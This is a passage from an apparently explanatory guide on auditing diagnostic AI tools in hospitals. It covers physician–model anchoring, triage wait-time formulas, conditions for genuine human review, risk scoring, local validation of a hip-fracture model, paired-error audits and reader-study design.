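The transcripts also suggested that the physicians and the model influenced each other. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Everett and colleagues sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first. The difference is large, though the sample is small. *From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 preprint, reports this overlap even though the model was instructed to finish its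 own analysis before considering the physician's answers. A physician who finds all her diagnoses on the model's list could take this as independent confirmation when the model has partly repeated what she told it.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, followed this up with 61 published cases and 21 variants of eight models. They gave each model the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's reasoning raised the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, although they may simply have copied the diagnosis from it. The misleading reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate at its high reasoning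 setting did not fall.

The models also repeated, on average, 32% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the share fell to 5%. Because the effect varies so much between models, an auditor should run the hospital's own test cases with and without a physician's answer attached.

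A hospital can record the physician's opinion without giving it to the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their judgement before they see the output, and that the hospital send disagreements to a second clinician who works independently. This protects the independence of both opinions, but it takes extra time and staff may not follow it. Even in Everett and colleagues' supervised sessions, 6 of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group departed from the instructions in at least one case. An auditor should expect more departures in a busy department and look for them in the timestamps.

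### Tools that control the queue or the number of readers

When an AI tool sorts the reading queue, a radiologist can correct the tool's diagnosis but not the time a patient has already waited. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the FDA, provides formulas for these waits. The wait is measured from when an image enters the queue until a clinician first opens it.

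Take a simple case in which scans arrive at random and one radiologist finishes each scan before starting the next. Reading times vary randomly (they follow an exponential distribution), with the same average, *S*, for flagged and unflagged scans. Let ρ be the share of her time that all the scans take up, and ρ₊ the share that flagged scans take up. The average waits are then:

- without sorting: ρ*S* / (1 − ρ)
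- with sorting, for flagged scans: ρ*S* / (1 − ρ₊)
- with sorting, for unflagged scans: ρ*S* / [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)]

Suppose that a scan takes 30 minutes on average and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The clot detector in the worked example flags about a quarter of scans, so ρ₊ is 0.2. Without sorting, the average wait is 120 minutes. With sorting, it is 30 minutes for flagged patients and 150 for unflagged patients. On average, the 132 patients whose clots the tool flags wait 90 minutes less, while the 18 whose clots it misses wait 30 minutes longer. Even if the radiologist finds all 18 missed clots, those patients have already waited longer. The average over all patients remains 120 minutes because sorting gives the radiologist no extra time to read scans; as a radiographer told Thieme and colleagues, triage "just reallocates existing capacity".

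Patients with other urgent conditions can also lose time. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department with software for strokes caused by a blocked large artery but none for subdural bleeding, a bleed between the brain and the skull. With the tool set to a false positive rate of about 20%, stroke patients saved the most time, and patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer. With still more false alarms, the benefit for stroke patients shrank and the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes. Adding a tool for subdural bleeding solved that problem but delayed patients with another kind of bleed, for which the department had no tool. No hospital has yet confirmed these results, partly because the necessary timestamps are hard to collect. Even so, an audit limited to the condition the tool detects would miss this kind of harm.

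Some scans can also wait much longer even when the average wait falls. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a queue using data from a German university hospital. Sorting scans by urgency cut the average time to a report for a pneumothorax from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes, or nearly 20 hours. Lowering the threshold so that the software missed only 5% of cases, instead of 18%, did not shorten the longest wait. Moving any scan to the front once it had waited a set time cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5. A hospital can introduce such a limit without changing the model.

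Some tools also determine how many physicians read a case. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. If the score is wrongly low, the single radiologist can still find the cancer, but there is no second reader to catch it if the first misses it. Other tools remove the physician from some cases. *Beyond autonomy* describes ChestLink, certified for use in Europe, which reports 36.4% of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and has a sensitivity of 99.9%. Because no physician reviews those X-rays before the report goes out, an auditor has to ask radiologists to read a sample of them afterwards.

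### Signing off a finished assessment

A physician may also approve an assessment after the AI has interviewed the patient and drafted a diagnosis and plan, as in studies of Google's AMIE system. She can reject a conclusion that does not follow from the recorded history. But if the AI never asked about a recent long flight, she may see nothing in the record that suggests a blood clot, and the patient may have already left.

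Late approval also makes it easier to skip the evidence. An intensive care doctor told Thieme et al. that colleagues might not open the X-ray, especially on busy nights, if AI filled in the note confirming a feeding tube's position. The doctor suggested making them open it before the software could complete the note. An auditor can check whether the X-ray was opened before approval by comparing the first opening time in the image viewer's log with the time of the signature.

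### The conditions for a real review

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection they need. In a diagnostic workflow, it also matters whether the physician knows anything the tool does not.

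| Condition | Evidence an auditor can collect |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Timestamps for opening and signing each case, compared with the time a competent reader needs; queue length by shift |
| Access to the underlying data | User permissions; logs showing whether she opened the images or records before signing |
| Information the tool lacks | Screen recordings showing whether she consulted earlier scans and notes; observation of whether she spoke to the patient or the treating team |
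| Competence | Her accuracy without the tool on cases with known diagnoses; staffing rotas showing who reviews at night |
| Authority to disagree | Written policy; interviews with junior staff; records of what happened after past disagreements |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Extra steps needed to override; productivity targets; staff appraisals |

Timestamps can be misleading because a scan may stay open while the radiologist answers the phone. Screen recordings of a smaller sample show what she did in that time, although people may work more carefully when they know they are being recorded.

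Thieme and colleagues' study shows why access to images and knowledge of the patient matter. The intensive care nurses had no permission to open X-rays, so a nurse who received an alert about a tube could not have checked it. A doctor might know that the patient has a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach lies above the diaphragm. This can make a correctly placed tube look misplaced on the X-ray, and someone who knows the history can recognise the false alarm.

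Junior doctors may hesitate to overrule the AI even when they have the final say. Interviewees in the same study expected that less experienced staff might be "not confident in overruling" it, and one radiographer thought they might not be "brave" enough to trust their own convictions. Without AI, junior doctors often asked a senior colleague to confirm their reading. At night that colleague might be busy with an emergency, and one doctor admitted that someone under pressure might then confirm a tube "just for confirming sake". These are the expectations of a few people at one hospital about software they had not used, and some were describing colleagues rather than themselves. They still suggest that an auditor should interview junior staff separately from their supervisors and observe a night shift.

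A workflow can subtly penalize physicians for disagreeing with a diagnostic aid. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a radiologist who disagrees often will fall behind her colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an override should not harm a person's career where managers measure throughput. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent. It also notes that most independent evaluations of oversight were done under simulated conditions, so a hospital needs evidence from its own wards.

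An absence of overrides is a warning sign that is easy to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software engineering, points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. If radiologists accepted all 251 flags in the worked example, they would accept 119 false alarms.

### Scoring the risks

Once the map is complete, the auditor can carry out the failure modes and effects analysis. For each way a step could go wrong, the auditor scores severity (how bad the harm would be), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard it is for existing safeguards to catch the failure before it does harm). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk score, which Liu and colleagues call the risk priority number.

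In this calculation, the physician's review affects the detection score, which is a claim about how likely an error is to be caught. Suppose the hospital in the worked example scans its 1,000 patients over a year and scores each element from 1 to 4. An occurrence score of 3 covers errors that happen anywhere from once a month to several times a week. The hospital gives missed clots the best detection score, 1, because a radiologist reads every scan.

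| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection, as claimed | Risk score | Severity × occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails to flag a clot, and the patient goes untreated | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| False alarm leads to unnecessary treatment | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Output arrives after the radiologist has signed the report | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 |

Late output is the most urgent problem by these scores and missed clots the least, but nobody has tested whether radiologists find the clots that the tool misses. Suppose the auditor tests this and finds that radiologists using the software catch only 9 of the 18. A detection score of 3 would then be more realistic, and the risk score for missed clots would rise from 12 to 36, the highest of the three. If the hospital followed the original scores, it would fix its data connection first, while nine patients a year went home with an untreated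 clot.

The detection score also depends on the arrangement. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the software's output may deserve a good score for catching clots the software missed. But if the software also sorts the queue, she may find a clot only after the delay has harmed the patient, which does not count as detection in time.

Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a hip fracture tool in which the auditors scored each risk for severity and occurrence but not for detection. Most of the risks would have been hard to detect in the existing workflow, so their detection scores would have been nearly the same. Multiplying every risk score by the same number does not change the order of the risks. In the table above, missed clots rank first if detection is left out or if all three failures get a detection score of 4.

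An auditor can use either method until someone has measured how well the physicians detect errors. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues use them only to rank risks, not to decide whether a tool is safe enough. If the hospital introduces a second reading that catches most of the missed clots, a ranking that leaves out detection will not reflect the improvement until the auditor measures detection and includes it.

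## Testing the tool alone and comparing its errors with physicians' errors

An auditor needs to identify a tool's errors before measuring how well physicians catch them. Testing the tool without a physician measures its accuracy and gives the auditor wrong outputs to show physicians later. If physicians have also diagnosed the same cases without the tool, the auditor can count how often both were wrong. Those cases limit what a physician's review can achieve, because neither the physician nor the tool reached the right diagnosis.

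### Accuracy on local cases at the threshold in use

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The test images came from other emergency patients at the same hospital, 200 with a fracture and 200 without, and five radiologists also read them. The reference standard combined X-ray reports with later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up.

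The researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hip with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen hip without one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its preset threshold of 0.62, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, both higher than any of the doctors achieved.

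The researchers then ran the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the same threshold sensitivity fell to 75%, so the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this drop would make the model clinically unusable there.

The AUC did not reflect the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores are lower at a new hospital, fractures can still rank above healthy hips even though many fractures score below the 0.62 threshold. To catch 97.4% of the Stanford fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity to 87.8%. They chose that threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 81 images, so the result is probably optimistic. A hospital should choose a threshold on one set of local cases and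 check it on another.

A radiologist at Stanford might not have noticed the drop in sensitivity, because specificity at the original threshold was 100%, so every flag was correct. If 14% of hips had a fracture, as in the Adelaide emergency patients, about 0.7% of unflagged hips would contain a fracture at the Adelaide accuracy. At the Stanford accuracy, 3.9% would, which is over five times as many.

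The choice of physicians for comparison also matters, because the emergency doctors who first act on an X-ray may not be radiologists. In the study, non-radiologists had an AUC of 0.902, and radiologists using ordinary monitors had 0.943. The scoring rule also affected the comparison. Readers could answer that a fracture was likely but needed further imaging, and the main analysis did not count this as finding the fracture. When the researchers counted it as a positive finding, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, close to the model's.

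### Reviewing errors one by one

The model made ten errors on the 400 Adelaide images: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. A radiologist examined all ten and noticed that abnormal bones appeared unusually often. The researchers then searched the full set and found six hips with severe deformities or Paget's disease, which enlarges and deforms bone. The model was wrong on three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all images. This is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the 50% error rate runs from about 12% to 88%, but it gives the hospital a specific group of cases to check next. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring such cases and, if the problem is real, excluding them from the tool's intended use.

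One of the missed fractures was badly displaced, meaning the broken ends of the bone had moved well apart. In The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), Oakden-Rayner describes it as an image that "even a lay person would recognise as completely abnormal". The summary figures did not reveal this error. The AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, because a fracture can score below the threshold but still above almost every healthy hip.

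The researchers also looked at saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The model seemed to rely on a curve along the inner edge of the bone and often ignored the outer edge, even when the fracture was visible there. The researchers suggest that the displaced pieces may have formed a smooth curve by chance. However, saliency maps are unreliable, and one error is not enough to confirm this explanation.

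For each error, an auditor should also record what a physician would need to do to notice it. A radiologist who opened the image of the displaced fracture would see it immediately, but one who skipped unflagged images could send the patient home with a broken hip. Radiologists might miss a very faint fracture even if they looked carefully. Each error lowers the tool's sensitivity by the same amount, but missing the displaced fracture is a reason to make sure that radiologists open every image, while missing the faint one may call for another scan.

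### Subgroups and deliberately difficult inputs

An auditor can define subgroups by patient characteristics, such as age, or by features of the clinical task, such as the type of fracture. Error review may suggest others, as it did with abnormal bones. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often haven't labelled the features that matter most, so someone has to go back through the images to label them. This can be worth the effort, as it was for the collapsed-lung detector that relied on chest drains. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

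When a physician makes the final decision, the auditor also needs to know the physician's accuracy in each subgroup. In the hip study, the radiologists outperformed the model in only one reported subgroup, subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964. There were only nine such fractures, but if the difference is real, a radiologist's review could compensate for the model's weakness. If the radiologists and the model both do badly in a subgroup, asking radiologists to check the output more carefully may not help.

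Adversarial testing means trying inputs that are likely to make the tool fail. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which the left and right markers on a chest X-ray, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead a COVID-19 detector. For LLMs, Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy changes when the same clinical facts are reordered, that models accept unsafe premises, and that repeated runs can give different answers. An auditor can test for these problems by reordering the facts in each case, inserting a dangerous assumption, and running each case several times. Repeated runs matter because a physician usually sees one answer and can't tell that another run would have produced a different diagnosis.

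The test set should also include cases that the tool cannot analyse. The hip model doesn't work on hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the Adelaide images before the researchers excluded them. The software recognises these images and sets them aside. An auditor has to check that the physician can tell "no fracture found" from "not analysed", since both could appear to her as an image without a flag.

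### Correct diagnoses reached through unsafe steps

During a hospital stay, an LLM-based tool may recommend a series of steps, such as ordering tests, starting treatment and revising the diagnosis as results arrive. Scoring only the final diagnosis would miss errors in the earlier steps. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI systems on 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital. They also tested four of the systems on 96 US admissions from the MIMIC-IV database and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark. At each stage of a case, the systems received only the results that clinicians could have had by then.

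The table shows what happened in the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis. A decision is potentially harmful if it could credibly have led to moderate or severe harm if staff had followed it. A decision is unacceptable if the evidence available at the time could not justify it.

| Source of cases | At least one potentially harmful decision (95% interval) | At least one unacceptable decision (95% interval) |
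|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

The most common failure at the Chinese hospital was omitting an urgent action, followed by settling on a diagnosis too early. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs there, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially harmful decision.

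To calculate these rates, the researchers had an AI judge score every decision, then corrected its results using clinicians' ratings of a sample of 300 runs. Three people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision in the sample, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The AI judge had classed 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% based on the clinicians' ratings.

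AI judges also disagreed with each other. On a subset of the hospital runs, the main judge flagged a potentially harmful decision in about 97% of successful runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 74.5%, and GLM-4.7-Flash in 60.0%. An auditor could use an AI judge to find decisions for physicians to review, but should not report its harm rate as a finding. Clinicians are an imperfect standard too. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors for potential harm, and their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was.

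None of these decisions reached a patient, and no physician had the chance to stop them. The rates therefore measure the errors a physician would have to catch. If she sees only the final diagnosis and it is correct, she has no reason to suspect that the system failed to recommend an urgent drug on the first day, and by then it may be too late to give it. An auditor should rate each decision separately and find out which ones a physician reviews before staff act on them.

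The test also has to present evidence in the order it would become available in the case. When Chen and colleagues gave the systems the complete record from the start, the share of acceptable final diagnoses barely changed, at about 78%. But the AI judge found an unacceptable intermediate decision in 88.7% of runs, compared with 55.3% when results arrived step by step. In about half of the intermediate decisions, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist.

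A physician who does notice an error may need to do more than reject it. The researchers took 150 cases at the system's first error and compared several ways of continuing. Without feedback, the system resolved the error at the next stage 24.0% of the time. Telling it only that the decision was not accepted raised the rate to 24.8%, while explaining the problem and the right action raised it to 73.6%. However, a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared within two stages in 30.2% of cases after an explanation, compared with 19.7% after a rejection alone. A physician who corrects such a tool therefore has to keep checking it. An AI model drafted the explanations, so physicians' own corrections might work better or worse.

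### Why equally accurate tools can differ in value

A tool that is as accurate as a physician adds nothing if it fails on exactly the same cases. But its failures will probably differ from the physician's, because software does not get tired or stop searching early. Liu and colleagues report that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality.

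But some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. They also cite a mammography study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. LLMs may also share physicians' mistakes because they learned largely from text that people wrote.

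In comparisons on written cases, physicians sometimes found the correct diagnosis when an AI tool missed it, and sometimes missed it too. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) compared physicians with several LLMs. It reports that when an LLM failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians listed it in 30–38% of those cases, depending on the model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that five AI systems all got the same eight of 150 primary care cases wrong. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered was also wrong. The eight are an extreme selection, but in cases like these, agreement between physician and tool would be falsely reassuring.

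### The paired-error audit

The amount of overlap depends on the task, the patients, the physicians and the version of the model, so Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure it before adopting an LLM. The same method works for other diagnostic aids. The auditor:

1. sets the acceptable limits and the reference standard in advance
2. records a physician's diagnosis and plan for each case before she sees the tool's output
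3. runs a fixed version of the tool on the same information
4. scores both against the reference standard and sorts the cases into four groups
5. reports the counts overall and for different types of case
6. repeats the audit with physicians using the tool.

Comparing the tool's errors with the physician's sorts cases into four groups: those both get right, those only the physician gets wrong, those only the tool gets wrong, and those both get wrong. The tool could help the physician correct the errors that only she makes, but she could also adopt the errors that only the tool makes.

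The reference standard has to be independent of both the tool and the physicians. If the audit uses the original radiology report as the standard, it will count every case that only the physician got wrong as an error by the tool. On a yes-or-no question, it will also count the tool as correct whenever it made the same error as the physician.

In an example by Amoei and colleagues, a hospital audits 1,000 cases and finds physician-only errors in 8.0%, tool-only errors in 6.0% and shared errors in 1.5%.

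| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Physician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The physician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the tool in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. Both were actually wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times as many. The tool is wrong in 15 of the 95 cases that the physician gets wrong (16%), but in only 60 of the 905 that she gets right (7%), so it is less reliable in the cases where she most needs help.

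The auditor can also calculate a correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together:

(0.015 − 0.095 × 0.075) / √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.10

The correlation of 0.10 and the ratio of 2.1 describe the same 15 cases, though the correlation looks small by comparison. When errors are rare, a few extra shared ones can double the ratio without raising the correlation much. Reporting the four counts is therefore safer than reporting either summary alone.

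Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed a limit such as 1.2 times the number expected under independence. The tool in the example would fail, even though it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the physician gets wrong, because the rule does not measure how much the tool could help. A hospital could instead limit the shared errors themselves, more strictly for errors that could cause serious harm, and weigh the 80 possible corrections against the 60 possible new mistakes. It could also restrict the tool to types of case in which overlap is low.

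The auditor should count different kinds of error separately. For a clot detector, the auditor would make one table for patients with a clot and another for patients without, because missing a clot causes different harm from reporting one that isn't there.

### From paired errors to final decisions

The four counts limit how well the physician and tool can do together, assuming that she never changes a correct answer when the tool agrees with it and that shared errors remain errors. If she chooses the correct answer whenever only one of them is right, only the 15 shared errors remain, for an error rate of 1.5%. If she keeps all her own errors and adopts all of the tool's, the rate is 1.5 + 8.0 + 6.0 = 15.5%.

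The next table compares three tools that are each wrong in 75 of the 1,000 cases, used by the same physician.

| Shared errors | Physician-only errors | Tool-only errors | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 0 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| 15 | 80 | 60 | 1.5% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 95 | 75 | 0% | 17.0% |

With less overlap, the tool can correct more of the physician's errors, but she also has more chances to adopt one of the tool's errors. The tool in the first row can't make her less accurate because it is never wrong when she is right. A tool that shares few of her errors is more valuable only if she can usually tell whether she or the tool is right when they disagree.

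Two quantities describe how well she does this. Let *r* be the share of physician-only errors that the tool leads her to correct, and *s* the share of tool-only errors that she adopts. The aided error rate, in percent, is then:

1.5 + 8(1 − *r*) + 6*s*

If she ignores the tool, *r* and *s* are both 0 and the rate is 9.5%. If she corrects 60% of her own errors and adopts 10% of the tool's, the rate is 1.5 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 5.3%, lower than either achieves alone. If she corrects only 30% and adopts 50%, the rate is 1.5 + 5.6 + 3.0 = 10.1%, and she would do better without the tool. In this example, she benefits whenever 8*r* is greater than 6*s*.

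Real data show where this formula is too simple. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China to classify voice problems from recordings and patient information. There were seven possible categories. One to two weeks later, the clinicians saw their own answers alongside the AI's and could change them. The results imply the following counts for 800 assessments:

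| | Example | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 296 |
| Only the physician wrong | 80 | 240 |
| Only the tool wrong | 60 | 102 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 162 |
| Both wrong, expected if independent | 7 | 133 |
| Ratio of observed to expected | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The voice study has the lower ratio but the higher correlation, so a limit based on the ratio would mean something different for each task.

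The clinicians adopted the AI's correct answer in 94 of the 240 cases that only they had got wrong, and its wrong answer in 24 of the 102 that only the AI had got wrong. With these values, the formula predicts 332 errors after the clinicians saw the AI's answers. They made 346, compared with 402 before seeing them. The prediction differs because the formula leaves out other changes the clinicians made. They abandoned about 15 correct answers that the AI had agreed with, replaced 4 other correct answers with a wrong answer that the AI had not suggested, and corrected 5 shared errors. Some of these changes may simply reflect a second look at the case.

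The study also shows that some shared errors are easier to notice than others. In 87 of the 162, the clinician and the AI gave different wrong answers, so a rule that sends disagreements to a second physician would have caught them. In the other 75, they gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers could not reveal the error. To find those errors, a hospital would need later test results or an independent review of cases in which the two agreed.

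### Sample size and changing errors

Shared errors are rare when both physician and tool are accurate, so measuring them takes many cases. In the 1,000-case example, the 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues treat 1,000 cases as a minimum for an outcome that affects 1% of patients, because an audit of that size would include only about ten such patients.

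Showing that overlap is low is even harder. Under the 1.2 limit, a hospital could accept a tool only if the whole confidence interval lay below about 0.86%. If the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would contain about seven shared errors on average, but the tool would pass only if there were two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that this would happen in 3% of such audits, and that even with 20,000 cases the tool would pass only 60% of the time. The hospital in the clot example scans 1,000 patients a year and would need 20 years to collect that many cases. Several hospitals could combine their cases, but their patients, scanners and physicians may differ in ways that affect the overlap. A single hospital may have to accept a wide confidence interval and use the audit mainly to find shared errors worth studying.

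The method also remains largely untested. Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and know of no published audit that reports all four counts for physicians working alone and a fixed LLM on a hospital's own cases.

Even accurate counts may change once physicians start using the tool. A radiologist who expects the software to catch clots may search less carefully and miss some that she would have found alone. An LLM that sees a physician's diagnosis may repeat it, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, so that an error only the physician would have made becomes one they share. The auditor therefore has to repeat the counts with physicians using the tool in its normal workflow. The values of *r* and *s* also depend on how physicians revise their opinions when they see the output and how often they follow wrong advice. Only experiments with physicians can measure these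 effects.

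## Measuring physicians with and without the tool

An auditor can count paired errors to learn what a physician and a tool could achieve together, but measuring what they actually achieve requires a reader study, an experiment in which physicians diagnose a fixed set of past cases with and without the tool. Nobody's treatment depends on the answers, so many physicians can read the same cases, and the auditor can score them all against one reference standard.

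### Three accuracies to compare

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI and recommends measuring the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Suppose radiologists find 90% of clots with the software. Unless the hospital also measures them without it, it can't tell whether the software helped, because they might have found 90% anyway. An increase from 85% to 90% would look like a success if nobody measured the software alone, even if the software finds 97% by itself with no more false alarms and the radiologists dismissed many of its correct flags. If nobody tested the radiologists and software together, the hospital would know only the range of results that its paired-error counts allow.

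The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on testing image-detection software, recommends that studies usually compare reading with the software to ordinary reading without it. For software that acts as a second reader, it also suggests a comparison with double reading by two clinicians. That comparison is useful to a hospital that could spend the same money on another radiologist.

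The agency recommends including the AUC or a similar summary in the main analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity. Readers should first make a clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then rate how likely the disease is. Both answers matter because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can rise without any change in decisions.

### One reading session or two

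In a sequential study, the physician reads a case alone and records her answer, then sees the tool's output and may revise it. In a crossover study, she reads each case in two sessions, once with the tool and once without. The gap between the sessions, known as the washout, gives her time to forget the case. She reads half of the cases with the tool first and the other half without it first, so practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

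A sequential study keeps the two readings close together, so they differ less by chance. But looking at a case a second time may improve the physician's answer even without the tool. She may also be less thorough in her first reading, or hold back from reporting a doubtful finding, because she knows the tool's answer is coming. As a remedy, the FDA suggests having her read some randomly chosen cases without the tool only, and not telling her which ones until she has answered.

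A crossover study avoids these problems but adds day-to-day variation in how each physician reads. The agency recommends at least four weeks between sessions. It gives the sequential design as an example for software that physicians consult after their own reading, and the crossover design for software whose output they can see throughout.

*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* used a balanced crossover to test software for finding prostate cancer on MRI scans. The researchers divided 480 cases into two groups. In the first session, radiologists read one group with the software and the other without it, and four weeks later they switched which group they read with the software. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* used a weaker design to test software that detects aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Three radiologists read every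 scan first without the software and then with it a month later. If practice had made them faster, the gain would have looked like an effect of the software.

### Readers, cases and clinical history

The readers should resemble the people who will use the tool, and they need training in how to use it before the study starts. A few readers with similar backgrounds, such as colleagues from one clinic, may respond to the output differently from other users. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* reports a chest X-ray study with 24 physicians, six each from radiology, internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine, with 1 to 38 years of experience. The group was broad but included no intensive care doctors, so a hospital where they act on X-rays before the radiologist does would still have to test some of them.

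In that study, 190 of the 238 X-rays (80%) showed an abnormality. Researchers often add diseased cases (called enrichment) because a random sample would contain too few of them. If half of the scans in a test of the clot detector contained a clot, about 86% of its flags would be right, compared with 53% in the worked example. The auditor can recalculate that percentage for the hospital's own prevalence. But radiologists who notice that almost every flag is right may trust the flags more than they would at work, and the auditor can't correct for that by recalculating.

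Researchers can also add unusually difficult cases. If the tool helps most with these, its average benefit in the study will be larger than in practice. The FDA accepts this practice but advises against choosing cases by how well the tool performed on them.

The physicians in the chest X-ray study were given no patient information except the image. This is common, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, because it isolates the effect of the software. But physicians normally use clinical history, which the tool may lack, so a study that withholds it can underestimate their unaided accuracy and make the tool look better by comparison.

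### Why readers and cases are both samples

A hospital wants to know how its radiologists will perform with future patients, but a study tests only a sample of readers and a sample of cases. Other readers or cases could have produced a different result. Multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for the chance variation from both samples.

A widely used version is the Obuchowski–Rockette model, which *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out. It describes the measured accuracy of reader *j* in condition *i*, with or without the tool, as a sum:

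accuracy*ᵢⱼ* = μ + τ*ᵢ* + R*ⱼ* + (τR)*ᵢⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

Here μ is a baseline and τ*ᵢ* is the effect of the condition, which the study is meant to measure. R*ⱼ* is the reader's general skill, which cancels out when the same people read in both conditions. (τR)*ᵢⱼ* is how much more or less than average this reader benefits from the tool, and it does not cancel out. ε*ᵢⱼ* is the remaining error, including chance variation in which cases the study contains. These errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, so a few unusually easy ones raise several readers' scores together.

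For a simple measure such as the share of correct diagnoses, the uncertainty in the average benefit has three parts. If *r* readers each read the same *c* cases in both conditions, its variance is:

V(readers)/*r* + V(cases)/*c* + V(rest)/(*r* × *c*)

The first part reflects how much the benefit differs between readers, and the second how much it differs between cases. Only more readers can reduce the first, and only more cases the second. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 percentage points between readers, 20 between cases and 40 for the remaining variation.

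| Study | Readings in each condition | Standard error of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 readers, 200 cases | 600 | 3.2 points |
| 3 readers, 800 cases | 2,400 | 2.5 points |
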